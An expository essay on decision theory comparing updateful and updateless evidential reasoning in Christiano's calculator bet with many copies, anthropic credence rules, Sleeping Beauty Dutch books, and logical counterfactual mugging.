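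An EDT agent that updates first now has credence 0.99 in X. It also notices that every copy who saw "true" has the same information and will reason in the same way, so if it accepts, they all accept. EDT counts what an act indicates about other agents, so the agent adds up their winnings. If X is true, 0.99N copies win $1 each. If X is false, 0.01N copies lose L each. The expected total is

0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 0.01N × L = (0.9801 − 0.0001L) × N,

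which is positive whenever L is below 9,801. The agent bets as a lone agent would with a credence of about 99.99%.

An updateless agent uses its starting credence of one half to value the policy "accept after seeing 'true'":

0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 0.01N × L = (0.495 − 0.005L) × N.

This is positive only when L is below 99, the threshold for a lone agent.

Suppose L is $1,000. After seeing the calculator's answer, the updateful EDT agent accepts because it expects a total gain of about 0.88N dollars. Before the calculator answers, the policy of accepting has an expected value of about −4.5N dollars, because the copies are equally likely to win a total of 0.99N dollars or lose a total of 10N dollars.

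### How one reading counts twice

The credence of 0.99 is not itself a mistake. If there are 200 statements like X, half of them true, and N is 10,000, then each true statement produces 9,900 readings of "true" and each false one produces 100. The true statements produce 990,000 of these readings in total and the false ones produce 10,000, so 99% of the copies who see "true" are looking at a true statement.

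But the bets come in groups, with 100 groups betting on true statements and 100 on false ones. The updateful EDT agent multiplies a whole group's winnings by a probability that describes single copies. It therefore counts the size of the 9,900-member groups twice, once in the credence, because most copies belong to them, and again in the payoff, because more members collect. At L = $1,000, the copies win $990,000 on the true statements and lose $10 million on the false ones.

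The proof that updateful and updateless agents agree assumed one decision in each world. Let n(w) be the number of copies who make a given observation in world w, and let u(w, a) now be the payoff to each of them from act a. The updateless agent maximises

Σ_w P(w) · n(w) · u(w, a).

An agent whose updated credences are proportional to P(w) · n(w) has already accounted for the number of copies. If it also multiplies each payoff by n(w), it maximises a sum weighted by P(w) · n(w)². For a calculator with reliability r and a starting credence of one half, the updateless threshold is r/(1 − r) and the updateful EDT threshold is the square of that. These thresholds are 9 and 81 for a calculator that is 90% reliable. Both are 1 for a calculator that is right half the time, because its readings provide no information.

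Trial and error could go wrong in the same way if all the copies run one learning rule and each copy that bets receives the group's total as its reward. When X is true, 0.99N learners each receive a reward of 0.99N, but when X is false, only 0.01N learners receive the penalty. If true and false statements are equally common, the rewards outweigh the penalties for any L below 9,801, and the learners acquire a habit of betting that loses money.

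Christiano concludes that an EDT agent should calculate expected utility from its starting credences, without updating them first. The number of copies in each world already has the same effect as updating. The calculation then gives 99% as the odds at which the agent should bet.

### What each assumption contributes

Christiano's argument assumes that the agent has impartial values, has many copies, treats doubt about mathematics like doubt about physical facts, and updates before it calculates. If any one of these assumptions is dropped, the threshold of 9,801 no longer follows.

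A selfish agent counts only the dollar it wins itself. Its expected gain is 0.99 − 0.01L even if it knows its copies will choose as it does, so it accepts the bet only if L is below 99.

The number of copies changes the threshold gradually. An agent that sees "true" counts itself and, if X is true, expects 99% of the other N − 1 copies to have seen the same. If X is false, it expects 1% of them to have done so. Its threshold is therefore

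99 × (1 + 0.99(N − 1)) / (1 + 0.01(N − 1)).

| Copies in total | Largest L that updateful EDT accepts | Largest L that the updateless agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | about 195 | 99 |
| 101 | 4,950 | 99 |
| Very many | close to 9,801 | 99 |

Under the assumption about mathematics, all the copies share a single unknown answer. Suppose instead that each copy bets on its own coin, which an imperfect detector reports as heads. About half of the coins land heads, so about 0.5N copies see "heads" and 99% of them are right. The group's total is 0.5N × (0.99 − 0.01L), and the threshold is 99 again. If the copies bet on a physical fact that is the same everywhere, like a constant of nature, the threshold would return to 9,801. An agent that was certain of every mathematical truth would not start with a credence of one half and would not need the calculator.

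Finally, an agent that skips the update and calculates with its starting credences is the updateless agent, with its threshold of 99.

### Causal decision theory, and the copies who saw "false"

CDT avoids the double count while still updating. A copy's choice has no causal effect on what the other copies do, so the agent counts only its own bet. With credence 0.99 in X, accepting adds 0.99 − 0.01L in expectation whatever the other copies do, so the agent accepts when L is below 99.

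Any theory that credits an agent with the choices of its copies shares this problem with EDT, because it will also give 9,801 if the agent updates first. For example, a theory might hold that the copies run the same computation and that the agent decides what this computation returns. The group would then be as large as it is for EDT, and the agent would multiply its winnings by the same credence.

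An EDT agent can also reach 99 by treating more copies as linked to it. Suppose the copies who see "false" are offered the reverse bet, which wins $1 if X is false and loses L if X is true. Their situation is like the agent's with the answers exchanged, so the agent may expect them to accept if it accepts. All N copies then bet on whatever their calculators show. Whether X is true or false, 0.99N of them win and 0.01N lose, for a total of (0.99 − 0.01L) × N, so the agent's credence in X no longer matters. At L = $1,000, accepting would cost the copies about 9N dollars.

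This solution depends on an offer that the original case doesn't include. If only the copies who see "true" get an offer, there are no bets on the other side to add, and the updateful EDT agent's threshold returns to 9,801. The updateless threshold is 99 with or without the second offer.

### Which credence should one copy among many have?

The credence of 0.99 assumed that a copy should reason as if it were a random member of the population. This is *anthropic* reasoning, which draws conclusions about the world from one's own position in it. Philosophers disagree about it. Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) sets out three rules for it.

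Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), an agent weights each world in proportion to the number of observers in it who see what the agent sees. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), the agent instead weights each world by the share of observers in a reference class who see what the agent sees. A maximal reference class includes all of the world's observers. A minimal one includes only those who see exactly what the agent sees. The share is then 1 in any world that contains such an observer, so the agent only rules out worlds that contain none.

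In the calculator case, SIA gives a ratio of 99 to 1 by comparing 0.99N observers with 0.01N. The maximal version of SSA gives the same ratio by comparing shares of the population. The two rules often conflict when worlds differ in population, but here the population is the same in both worlds. The minimal version of SSA leaves the credence in X at one half, since somebody sees "true" in either world.

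| Rule for credences | Credence in X after seeing "true" | Threshold under EDT | Threshold under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 0.99 | 9,801 | 99 |
| SSA, maximal reference class | 0.99 | 9,801 | 99 |
| SSA, minimal reference class | 0.5 | 99 | 1 |

The last row shows that refusing to update on the reading doesn't make every agent bet well. A CDT agent with the minimal rule bets at even odds, as if it had no calculator. It turns down the bet at L = $50, although the policy of accepting would gain the copies an expected 0.245N dollars.

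With EDT, the minimal rule gives a threshold of 99 for any number of copies. A lone agent who sees "true" can rule out all the worlds in which its calculator shows "false", so its credence in X rises to 0.99 as usual. With 100 copies, the chance that at least one sees "true" when X is false is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63, so the credence rises only to about 0.61. If X is false and at least one copy sees "true", the expected number who see it is about 1.58. The agent therefore compares 0.61 × 99 with 0.39 × 1.58 × L, which gives a threshold of 99 apart from rounding. As the population grows, the threshold depends less on the credence and more on the number of copies who see "true".

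Following the minimal rule still isn't the same as being updateless. In counterfactual mugging, if nobody hears Omega's request after heads, then hearing it rules out heads, so an agent that follows the minimal rule refuses to pay. The result can change if Omega's simulation of the agent counts as an observer who hears the request. Cooper and colleagues examine this possibility for CDT.

### The same pattern in Sleeping Beauty

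The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure, with a coin in place of X and wakings in place of copies. Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails. *Thirders* hold that her credence in heads on waking should be one third, as SIA implies, while *halfers* hold that it should stay at one half.

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) gives an example of the double count. At each waking Beauty chooses Left, which pays $5 if the coin landed heads, or Right, which pays $2 if it landed tails. In advance, always choosing Left is worth 0.5 × $5 = $2.50, and always choosing Right is worth 0.5 × 2 × $2 = $2. A thirder who follows EDT values Left at 1/3 × $5, about $1.67, and Right at 2/3 × 2 × $2, about $2.67, so she chooses Right. She counts the two tails wakings twice, once in her credence in tails and again in her winnings. A thirder who follows CDT counts only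 one payment, so she compares $1.67 with $1.33 and chooses Left. A halfer who follows EDT also chooses Left, because her values match the ones calculated in advance.

Bets offered at different times can turn this mistake into a certain loss. DiGiovanni presents a case that the philosopher Briggs published in 2010. With round numbers, Beauty can accept a bet on Sunday that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, which is worth $1.50 to her. At each waking she can accept another bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. A thirder who follows EDT counts both $6 wins on tails, so she values the second bet at −1/3 × $19 + 2/3 × $12, or about $1.67, and accepts it. After taking all the bets, she loses $2 whether the coin lands heads ($17 − $19) or tails (−$14 + 2 × $6).

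Halfers who follow CDT have the opposite problem. Hitchcock described a Dutch book against them in 2004. With similar numbers, the Sunday bet loses $13 on heads and wins $16 on tails, and the bet offered at each waking wins $11 on heads and loses $9 on tails. The halfer values the waking bet at 0.5 × $11 − 0.5 × $9 = $1, because she does not count the loss at her other waking. She also ends up losing $2 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

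These results suggest pairing CDT with thirding and EDT with halving. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) extend both pairings to one-player games in which the player forgets what happened earlier. They note that these games can also represent several copies of one agent that lack access to one another's information. The strategy that is best in advance is always an *equilibrium* for either pairing, meaning that a player already following it never has a reason to change her choice at a decision point.

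The converse does not hold, because an equilibrium can be worse than another strategy. In the coordination game from the first section, "$10 either way" is an equilibrium although "$20 either way" pays more. The calculator bet avoids this problem because the offer comes after only one reading and the copies' winnings add together. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2017) shows that EDT with halving can also fail if an agent's choice is linked to choices made on different but symmetrical evidence.

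### Making copies after a lottery win

Combining EDT and SIA has another consequence, which doesn't involve adding up the winnings of several bettors. Suppose an agent wants only to maximise donations to one charity. It has $10, which it can donate now or spend on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. It can also cheaply create up to 1,000 copies of itself in any state of knowledge, including its present one.

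Consider the plan of buying the ticket and creating 1,000 such copies if it wins. A winning world would then contain 1,001 observers in the agent's present state, and a losing world would contain one. Given that it follows the plan, SIA sets the agent's credence in winning at

(0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.91.

The agent expects the plan to raise $91 for the charity, so it prefers the plan to donating $10. The plan's expected donation is only $1 under the starting credences. The copies don't add to the donation and only make winning seem more likely to an agent that plans to create them. Under the minimal version of SSA, each outcome contains at least one observer in the agent's state, so the agent's credence in winning stays at 1% and it donates its $10.

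DiGiovanni grants that such plans, which he calls "managing the anthropic news", are counterintuitive. He compares them to older cases in which EDT favours an act for the news it brings, such as the smoking lesion, and thinks an EDT agent can accept these plans for the same reasons. But the lottery goes further than the smoking lesion, because the agent itself arranges for the observers whose number then affects its credence, while the correlation between smoking and cancer exists independently of the agent's plans.

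### The case for counting both

Some readers of Christiano's argument deny that the calculator agent makes a mistake. In their view, the reading is evidence that X is true, and the number of copies who bet along with the agent is a separate consequence of its choice. If X is true, many copies win and none who accept the bet can lose. An agent that cares about all of them should consider both facts.

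DiGiovanni defends a position of this kind. He accepts that an agent that can choose its policy beforehand should not choose one with a predictable loss. Before the experiment, Beauty has no evidence from waking up, so EDT tells her to commit to refusing the second bet. If she had no chance to commit, he sees nothing wrong with taking the bet. On waking, she believes that tails is more likely and that her choice settles what happens at both tails wakings. In his view, the outcome that did not occur no longer matters, even though it once had a probability of one half.

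*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* also denies that losing to such a set of bets always shows irrationality, but makes this claim only for halfers.

DiGiovanni also argues that the minimal rule doesn't always protect an EDT agent. In his example, ten people enter separate cubicles. A fair coin decides whether one of them, chosen at random, receives a red jacket (heads) or all ten do (tails). Everyone in a red jacket can take a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. In advance, the policy of accepting has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.1 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25 for each person. Under the minimal rule, a person who sees a red jacket gives heads a credence of one half. If she cares only about her own money, she values the bet at 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = $2 and accepts. An SIA agent with the same values has a credence of 1/11 in heads and refuses.

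So the credence that leads an EDT agent to the best policy depends on its values. In the calculator bet, an impartial EDT agent with many copies needs a credence of 0.5 in X to arrive at the threshold of 99, while a selfish one needs 0.99. DiGiovanni finds it bizarre that an agent's beliefs about the world should depend on how much it cares about others, or on whether it follows EDT or CDT. Someone undecided between the two theories would also have to be undecided about how to respond to evidence.

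This is a strong objection to using betting results to choose an anthropic rule. It is much weaker against the updateless calculation, which uses only the starting credences, the number of copies and the payoffs. As DiGiovanni himself notes, an updateless EDT agent acts the same way whichever anthropic rule it accepts. The agent can believe X is 99% likely and still refuse to risk $1,000, because it doesn't use that belief to value the bet.

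A commenter under DiGiovanni's article compares combining EDT with SIA to adding red twice when mixing purple paint. The red can go in before the blue or after it, but adding it both times doesn't give purple. The commenter's point is that the number of wakings can enter through the probabilities or through the payoffs, but not through both. DiGiovanni replies that SIA is about what to believe and EDT is about what to do, so they are not rival methods for the same task. He also rejects the assumption that their joint purpose is to produce the policy that is best in advance.

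### Reasons for a credence apart from betting

His reply is more convincing if there are reasons unrelated to betting to accept an anthropic rule. DiGiovanni offers a derivation. The probability that I make a certain observation in a given world is the probability that I exist there, multiplied by the probability that I am one of the observers who make it. If I am equally likely to be any observer in that world, the second factor is the share of its observers who make the observation. If I was certain to exist there, the product equals that share, which gives SSA with a maximal reference class. If my chance of existing was proportional to the number of observers, the product is proportional to the number who make the observation, which gives SIA.

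The derivation depends on the idea that I could have been any of the observers. A defender of the minimal rule can answer that I could only have been the person I am. DiGiovanni finds the first view plausible but doesn't claim to refute the second.

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, asks which credence in heads would be most accurate. Whatever credence Beauty adopts, she will have it once after heads and twice after tails. The credence with the highest expected accuracy is one half if the two tails wakings share the weight of one outcome, and one third if each gets the full weight. Schwarz argues for sharing the weight, because otherwise a person who was unsure whether the universe keeps splitting into copies of her would grow more and more confident that it does, without any relevant evidence. Yet he also holds that Beauty's evidence on waking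 supports a probability of one third for heads, so he separates how she should revise her beliefs from what her evidence supports. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, rejects Schwarz's defence of one half and gives a new argument for one third, based on what Beauty should believe while she is dreaming.

An agent can settle its policy for calculators before this dispute ends. DiGiovanni agrees that an agent that expects such bets and can bind itself should become updateless about the evidence it has yet to receive. If it does so before looking at the calculator, it will refuse to risk $1,000. His defence of the larger bet applies to an agent that first considers what to do after seeing the reading.

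## Whether proving something should change the odds

The calculator gives physical evidence about a mathematical statement, and one reading in a hundred is wrong. An agent can also learn by proving statements. A commenter under Christiano's post argues, in an example last revised in May 2026, that an updateful EDT agent with copies can bet badly even after a correct proof, although proof seems safer than the calculator.

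An agent gives a credence of one half to each of two statements, Y1 and Y2, such as "the millionth digit of pi is even" and "the two-millionth digit of pi is even", and treats them as independent. X is the statement that both are true, so its starting credence is one quarter. The agent has time to try to prove only one of them. It will succeed if that statement is true, so a failed attempt tells it that the statement is false. A bookmaker offers anyone who has a proof a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses L dollars if X is false.

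Suppose first that the agent has no copies and works on Y1. Before it starts, it thinks X is three times as likely to be false as true, so it would accept the bet only if L were below about 33 cents. Once it has proved Y1, X is true exactly when Y2 is, so its credence in X rises to one half and it accepts any L below $1, triple the earlier limit. An updateless agent's limit triples too. By its starting credences, the policy "accept after proving Y1" wins $1 with probability one quarter and loses L with probability one quarter, so the policy is worth having when L is below $1.

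### Odds of 2 to 1

Now suppose there are N copies who care about their total winnings. Half of them work on Y1 and half on Y2.

A copy that has proved Y1 still has a credence of one half in X. If it follows EDT, it may also take its own choice as evidence about the copies that proved Y2, since their position mirrors its own. If X is true, all N copies have a proof, and all of them win $1. If X is false, Y2 must be false, so only the N/2 copies that proved Y1 place a bet, and each loses L. The expected total from accepting is

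0.5 × N − 0.5 × (N/2) × L = (0.5 − 0.25L) × N,

which is positive whenever L is below $2. The copy will bet at up to 2 to 1, risking $2 to win $1.

We can find the break-even odds in advance by counting winners and losers in the four cases, which are equally likely under the starting credences.

| Case | Copies with a proof | Total if they all accept |
|---|---|---|
| Y1 and Y2 both true | N | +N |
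| Only Y1 true | N/2 | −(N/2) × L |
| Only Y2 true | N/2 | −(N/2) × L |
| Neither true | 0 | 0 |

The average is 0.25 × (1 − L) × N, so the policy of accepting breaks even at L = $1, or odds of 1 to 1. At L = $1.50, a copy with a proof expects the group to gain 0.125N dollars, but calculated in advance, the policy of accepting loses an average of 0.125N dollars.

The disagreement comes from the copies that proved Y2. Viewed in advance, they win in one case and lose in another, where only Y2 is true. A copy that has proved Y1 can rule out the second case, so it counts their winnings and none of their losses.

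As in the calculator bet, the updateful agent in effect weights each case by the square of the number of bettors. Here, though, switching to the minimal anthropic rule doesn't help, because N/2 copies prove Y1 whether or not Y2 is true, so SIA and both versions of SSA all give X a credence of one half. The example also works without a huge universe, since one copy working on each statement is enough to double the odds.

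### The commenter's Dutch book

The commenter uses this mistake to construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent accepts one by one even though it can lose and cannot gain from them overall. Each copy knows which statement it will work on. The bets for a copy assigned to Y1 are as follows.

| | First bet, before the attempt | Second bet, after a proof | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y1 is false | $0 | no offer | $0 |
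| X is true | −$1.00 | +$0.70 | −$0.30 |
| Y1 is true but X is false | +$1.10 | −$1.20 | −$0.10 |

The last two rows each have a starting credence of one quarter, so the first bet is worth 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.25 × $1.00, or 2.5 cents, and the copy accepts it. If the attempt fails, neither bet pays anything.

If the attempt succeeds, the copy's credence in X is one half. If it counted only its own money, it would value the second bet at 0.5 × $0.70 − 0.5 × $1.20 = −$0.25 and refuse. But an EDT agent that also counts the copies who proved Y2 expects N wins if X is true and N/2 losses if X is false. The group's expected gain is 0.5 × $0.70 × N − 0.5 × $1.20 × N/2 = $0.05 × N, so the copy accepts.

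The two bets never make money for any copy, and they lose an average of 10 cents. This is not a sure loss in the strictest sense, because half the time a copy's statement is false and it breaks even. But a copy that succeeds in its proof is certain to lose, and when it accepts the second bet, it can work out that it will end up either 30 cents or 10 cents down.

The bookmaker can make the loss certain from the start by adding a one-cent charge to the first bet that applies if Y1 is false. The first bet is then worth 2 cents, so the copy still accepts it and now loses money in all three rows.

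### White rooms and black rooms

Conitzer had already published a Dutch book with almost the same structure, using coins and a variant of Sleeping Beauty. Beauty wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she does not remember the Monday waking. A fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

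Before the experiment, a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers another bet, which costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin landed "opposite".

| | Second coin "grey" | Second coin "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | +22 | −20 |
| Second bet | −24 (one offer) | +18 (two offers) |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

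The first bet has a positive expected value for anyone. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. Three of the four equally likely combinations of coins include a white room, and the second coin lands "opposite" in two of those three, so her credence in "opposite" is 2/3. A CDT agent values the second bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses. An EDT agent reasons that if she accepts in a white room, she also accepts in a black one. She values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and accepts. In advance, the policy of accepting the second bet was worth 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −3.

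Conitzer also gives a version without memory loss, which matches the two statements most closely. Two Beauties, White and Black, share a bank account and cannot communicate. White wakes whenever the original Beauty would have woken in a white room, and Black wakes whenever the original would have woken in a black one. Each takes half of the first bet, and the pair again loses 2 whatever happens.

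| Two statements | Starting credence | Two Beauties | Starting credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Y1 is true, so only its provers bet | 1/4 | Only White wakes | 1/4 |
| Only Y2 is true, so only its provers bet | 1/4 | Only Black wakes | 1/4 |
| Both are true, so everyone bets | 1/4 | Both wake | 1/2 |
| Neither is true | 1/4 | (no such case) | |

Finding a proof of Y1 corresponds to waking as White, but the probabilities differ, so the bookmaker needs different stakes. White's credence that both are awake is 2/3, so the break-even odds in advance are 2 to 1, and EDT raises them to 4 to 1. Conitzer's bookmaker offers a bet at odds between these, risking 24 to win 9. For the provers, the corresponding odds are 1 to 1 and 2 to 1, and the commenter's second bet is also between the two, risking $1.20 to win 70 cents. Conitzer's Beauties always lose because at least one of them always wakes.

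Conitzer targeted the combination of halving and EDT, which escapes Hitchcock's Dutch book. Briggs offered a proof in 2010 that this combination is safe from every Dutch book, and *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) still defends the halfer position partly by rejecting CDT for the problem. According to Conitzer, Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. EDT multiplies the payoff by the number of wakings at which she would make the same choice, while halving leaves out a factor for the number of wakings she can't tell apart. The two effects cancel if these are the same wakings. But Beauty can tell a waking in a white room from one in a black room, and she would still make the same choice in both, so the extra factor in the payoff remains.

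### Whose choices go together?

An EDT agent could escape both Dutch books by treating its choice as evidence only about agents with exactly the same information. A copy that has proved Y1 would then count only the N/2 copies that also proved Y1. These copies all win if X is true and all lose if it is false. The expected total is therefore 0.5 × (N/2) × (1 − L), and the copy bets at 1 to 1.

Conitzer finds this restriction unreasonable. If we see Kim treat someone on her left kindly, we expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless we know of some relevant difference, such as poor hearing in one ear. A brain examination might show that Beauty uses separate parts of her brain to decide in white rooms and in black ones, in which case her choices in one would be weak evidence about her choices in the other. But the examination might equally show that the colour of the room has no influence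 on her decisions, and a defender of EDT needs an answer for that case too.

The same reply can be made about the two statements. When Y1 and Y2 are each about a digit of pi, the copies run the same program on different numbers, so it is hard to see why one would accept the bet and the other refuse. If Y1 were about prime numbers and Y2 about knots, the two proofs might leave the copies thinking quite differently.

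Their choices don't need to match perfectly. Suppose a copy's accepting rather than refusing raises by m the probability that the provers of Y2 would accept. The copy's threshold is then 1 + m dollars. The commenter's second bet works when m is above about 0.71, and Conitzer's works when m is above one third. With other stakes, a bookmaker could exploit any m above zero.

Narrowing the group also causes a problem in the calculator bet, where an updateful EDT agent reached the right odds by counting more copies, including those who saw "false" and were offered the reverse bet. The table gives the largest L at which each agent accepts, assuming the bookmaker offers the reverse bet.

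| Agents whose choices the bettor counts | Calculator bet | Two-statement bet |
|---|---|---|
| Updateful EDT, same evidence only | 9,801 | 1 |
| Updateful EDT, mirror-image evidence as well | 99 | 2 |
| Updateless, either group | 99 | 1 |

An updateful EDT agent therefore can't match the advance odds in both cases by always using a narrow group or always using a wide one. The updateless agent doesn't have to choose between them, because in each of these bets it gets the same threshold from either group.

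Another response is to change the credence. Suppose a copy that proves Y1 reasons as if it were a random member of the group that has proved something. If X is true, only half of that group proved Y1, but if only Y1 is true, the whole group did. The copy's credence in X is then 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third, and counting both groups' winnings brings its threshold back to $1. Conitzer considers the equivalent move for Beauty, leaving grey rooms out of the reference class. He objects that this is hard to justify except by where the bookmaker offers bets, which shouldn't affect a credence.

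### Does a group's loss show that its members are irrational?

Rational people can do badly as a group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but if both do, they end up worse off than if neither had. Conitzer replies that such cases depend on the players wanting different things, whereas White and Black both want to maximise the same account. The copies who share their winnings also have a common goal.

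The bookmaker doesn't need to know more than the bettor to win. Conitzer's bookmaker could sleep and forget along with Beauty, since he only has to see the colour of the room. With two Beauties, there can be two bookmakers, one for each. With the two statements, each bookmaker needs to know only whether the copy in front of him has found a proof. Even if the bookmakers announce their whole strategy at the start, the bettor learns nothing new from an offer. Conitzer concludes that the argument seriously weakens the case for EDT. He allows that EDT might still work if restricted to problems like the smoking lesion, where an act is evidence about something other than similar choices, but he doubts that anyone can define the restriction coherently.

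DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* cites Conitzer's case as another where the minimal anthropic rule fails to protect an EDT agent. The paper's distinction between agents who can commit and agents who can't also applies to the provers. A copy that could commit before starting work would take the first bet and rule out the second. A copy that already has a proof and made no such commitment would have no reason to care what the two bets were worth together in advance.

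That defence is harder to accept here than in the calculator bet, where the copies who took the larger bet might at least come out ahead. After the commenter's first bet, a copy that accepts the second is certain to lose money itself. It can justify accepting only by pointing to the other copies, who also lose money if they too have proofs. The updateful agent can reply that the first bet has already been made, and that if X is true the second reduces everyone's loss from $1 to 30 cents.

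### How the agent came by the proof

The two-statement bet doesn't depend on the statements being mathematical. Another commenter replaces Y1 and Y2 with claims about the universe's expansion rate and its density of ordinary matter, and the proofs with decisive experiments. If the claims are independent and each has a credence of one half, every number stays the same. Conitzer's version uses only coins. The trouble therefore comes from combining updated credences with a payoff that includes agents who learned something else, whether by proof or by measurement.

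*Self-locating belief and diachronic Dutch Books* gives a related case that doesn't assume EDT. An agent gives credence 1/2 to world w1 and 1/4 each to w2 and w3. It will receive either evidence E, which can occur in w1 or w2, or evidence E′, which can occur in w1 or w3. The agent updates only by ruling out worlds in which its evidence occurs nowhere, so its credence in w1 rises to 2/3 either way. Before updating, it regards a bet that loses $3 in w1 and wins $3 otherwise as fair. After updating, it regards a bet that wins $2 in w1 and loses $4 otherwise as fair. Together the bets lose $1 in every world.

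The agent knows beforehand that its credence in w1 will go up, which is a sign that it is updating wrongly. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, identifies the assumption that fails in cases like this. The theorems that protect agents who update by Bayes' rule assume that any two different things the agent might learn are incompatible. E and E′ violate this assumption because both are possible in w1.

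A copy assigned to Y1 meets the condition because it will learn either that Y1 is true or that Y1 is false, and these are mutually exclusive. It is therefore right to have a credence of one half in X after a proof. Its mistake is to add the winnings of the copies that proved Y2.

An agent that learns of a proof from someone else may not meet the condition. Suppose a helper settles both statements and shows the agent one proof, choosing at random if both are true. The agent sees a proof of Y1. The helper was certain to show this proof if only Y1 is true, but had a one-half chance of showing it if both are. The agent's credence in X should therefore be one third, and it should risk no more than 50 cents to win $1. If it had instead chosen beforehand to work on Y1 and found the same proof itself, it could risk up to $1.

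### Is the case against updating on proofs weaker?

The commenter who devised the two-statement bet thinks its problem is less serious than the calculator's, partly because such situations are less common than unreliable evidence about mathematical facts. The bet needs copies that prove different parts of one claim, and each copy must treat its own choice as evidence about the others. The error is also smaller. If Y1 and Y2 each had a starting credence of q, the advance threshold would be q/(1 − q) and the updateful EDT threshold would be twice that, whereas the error in the calculator case multiplied the threshold by 99.

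The commenter's other reason is that the lottery plan, in which an agent creates copies of itself if it wins, doesn't seem to carry over to learning by proof. Creating more copies that have proved Y1 in every world where Y1 is true would not make Y2 more likely.

Other commenters on the same post disagree about what to conclude. Finnveden thinks Conitzer's Dutch book shows that EDT should not be combined with any updating on empirical evidence, but says he is unsure about logical updates. JesseClifton does not find the updateful agent's calculator bet clearly wrong. He thinks the lottery plan is bad because EDT chooses acts based on what they are evidence for, and he suggests keeping updating but replacing EDT with a theory based on what an act would bring about.

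CDT is one such theory, and it does bet at 1 to 1 after a proof. But JesseClifton's examples include functional decision theory, which credits an agent with the choices of all copies that run the same computation. If those copies include the provers of both statements, an updateful agent using this theory would accept odds of up to 2 to 1, as EDT does.

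## What it means to ask how one would act if the answer were different

In the bets on calculators and proofs, the payouts depended on the true answer and on the bets agents actually placed. In counterfactual mugging, the payout also depends on what the agent would have done if a coin had landed the other way. Vladimir Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), a sequel to his original post. In this *logical counterfactual mugging*, Omega tells the agent that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would pay on an even digit.

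Before anyone computes the digit, an agent with credence one half in each answer assigns the policy of paying an expected value of $4,950, as with the coin. But Omega's prediction is harder to define. When a coin lands heads, Omega can work out what the agent would have done after tails, because the coin could have landed that way. If the digit is odd, Omega has to decide whether to hand over the reward, and for that it needs to know what the agent would do if the digit were even. No possible world contains an even digit in that place.

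A *logical counterfactual* is a claim about what would happen if a false mathematical statement were true. Ordinary logic can't evaluate such claims, because a contradiction implies everything. If the axioms prove that the digit is odd, adding "the digit is even" to them lets us derive both "the agent pays" and "the agent refuses".

Soares and Fallenstein show how this misleads a procedure that ranks policies by searching for proofs. For example, suppose a program always outputs "Low" in a setting where High pays 3, Medium pays 2 and Low pays 1. Arithmetic proves that the program does not output "Medium", and therefore also proves "if the program outputs 'Medium', the payoff is 3". The procedure may then pick Medium as the best policy.

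The procedure does not make this mistake about its own choice. If it proved that it would not choose some policy, it would then choose that policy, so no such proof can exist if arithmetic is consistent. This argument doesn't apply to a digit of pi, since the digit's value doesn't depend on anyone's choice and a short program can find it.

### Changing the program instead of the mathematics

Nesov proposes that Omega should alter the agent's program and leave pi alone. He illustrates this with the next digit, the 10,001st, which is 5. Suppose that the agent has a procedure, `Pi(n)`, that computes the nth digit, and that its program reads:

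`if (Is_Odd(Pi(n))) then Give("$100")`

With n set to 10,001, this program pays, because 5 is odd. Omega wants to know what the program would do with an even digit, so it replaces the test with the value "false":

`if (false) then Give("$100")`

The altered program doesn't pay, so Omega withholds the $10,000.

This surgery doesn't require an impossible world. Omega replaces the call to the procedure for computing pi with a value, without changing what the procedure itself returns. The result is a valid program that differs from the original. In Nesov's treatment of the physical coin, Omega likewise replaces the agent's record of how the coin fell and runs the rest of the program. He concludes that we should give up the intuition that a coin could have gone either way but a logical truth could not.

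Wei Dai suggested in a comment that we can keep the intuition if we treat the agent as unsure about its own program. If its calculation comes out "even", it might be the original program, which has correctly found an even digit, or it might be Omega's altered copy in a world where the digit is odd. An agent that can't tell which it is should act as if it did not know the digit, so it should pay. Like the earlier suggestion that the agent might be Omega's simulation, this argument doesn't give an agent a reason to pay if it is sure its program is intact.

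### Three policies and two predictors

Nesov wrote his post in reply to Dai, who had assumed a different kind of prediction, in which Omega runs the agent's program unaltered and the simulated agent therefore computes the true digit. Dai recommended paying only if one's own calculation shows an odd digit, the kind that brings the reward, which is called the *checking policy* here. If the digit is odd, the simulated agent finds this and pays, so Omega hands over $10,000. If the digit is even, the real agent finds this and keeps its $100. The agent does well in both cases, and Dai saw no reason for it to ignore its own computation.

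The table gives the value of each policy in advance, with credence one half in each answer.

| Policy | Omega makes the calculation come out "even" | Omega runs the agent on the true digit |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only if one's own calculation shows an odd digit | $0 | $5,000 |

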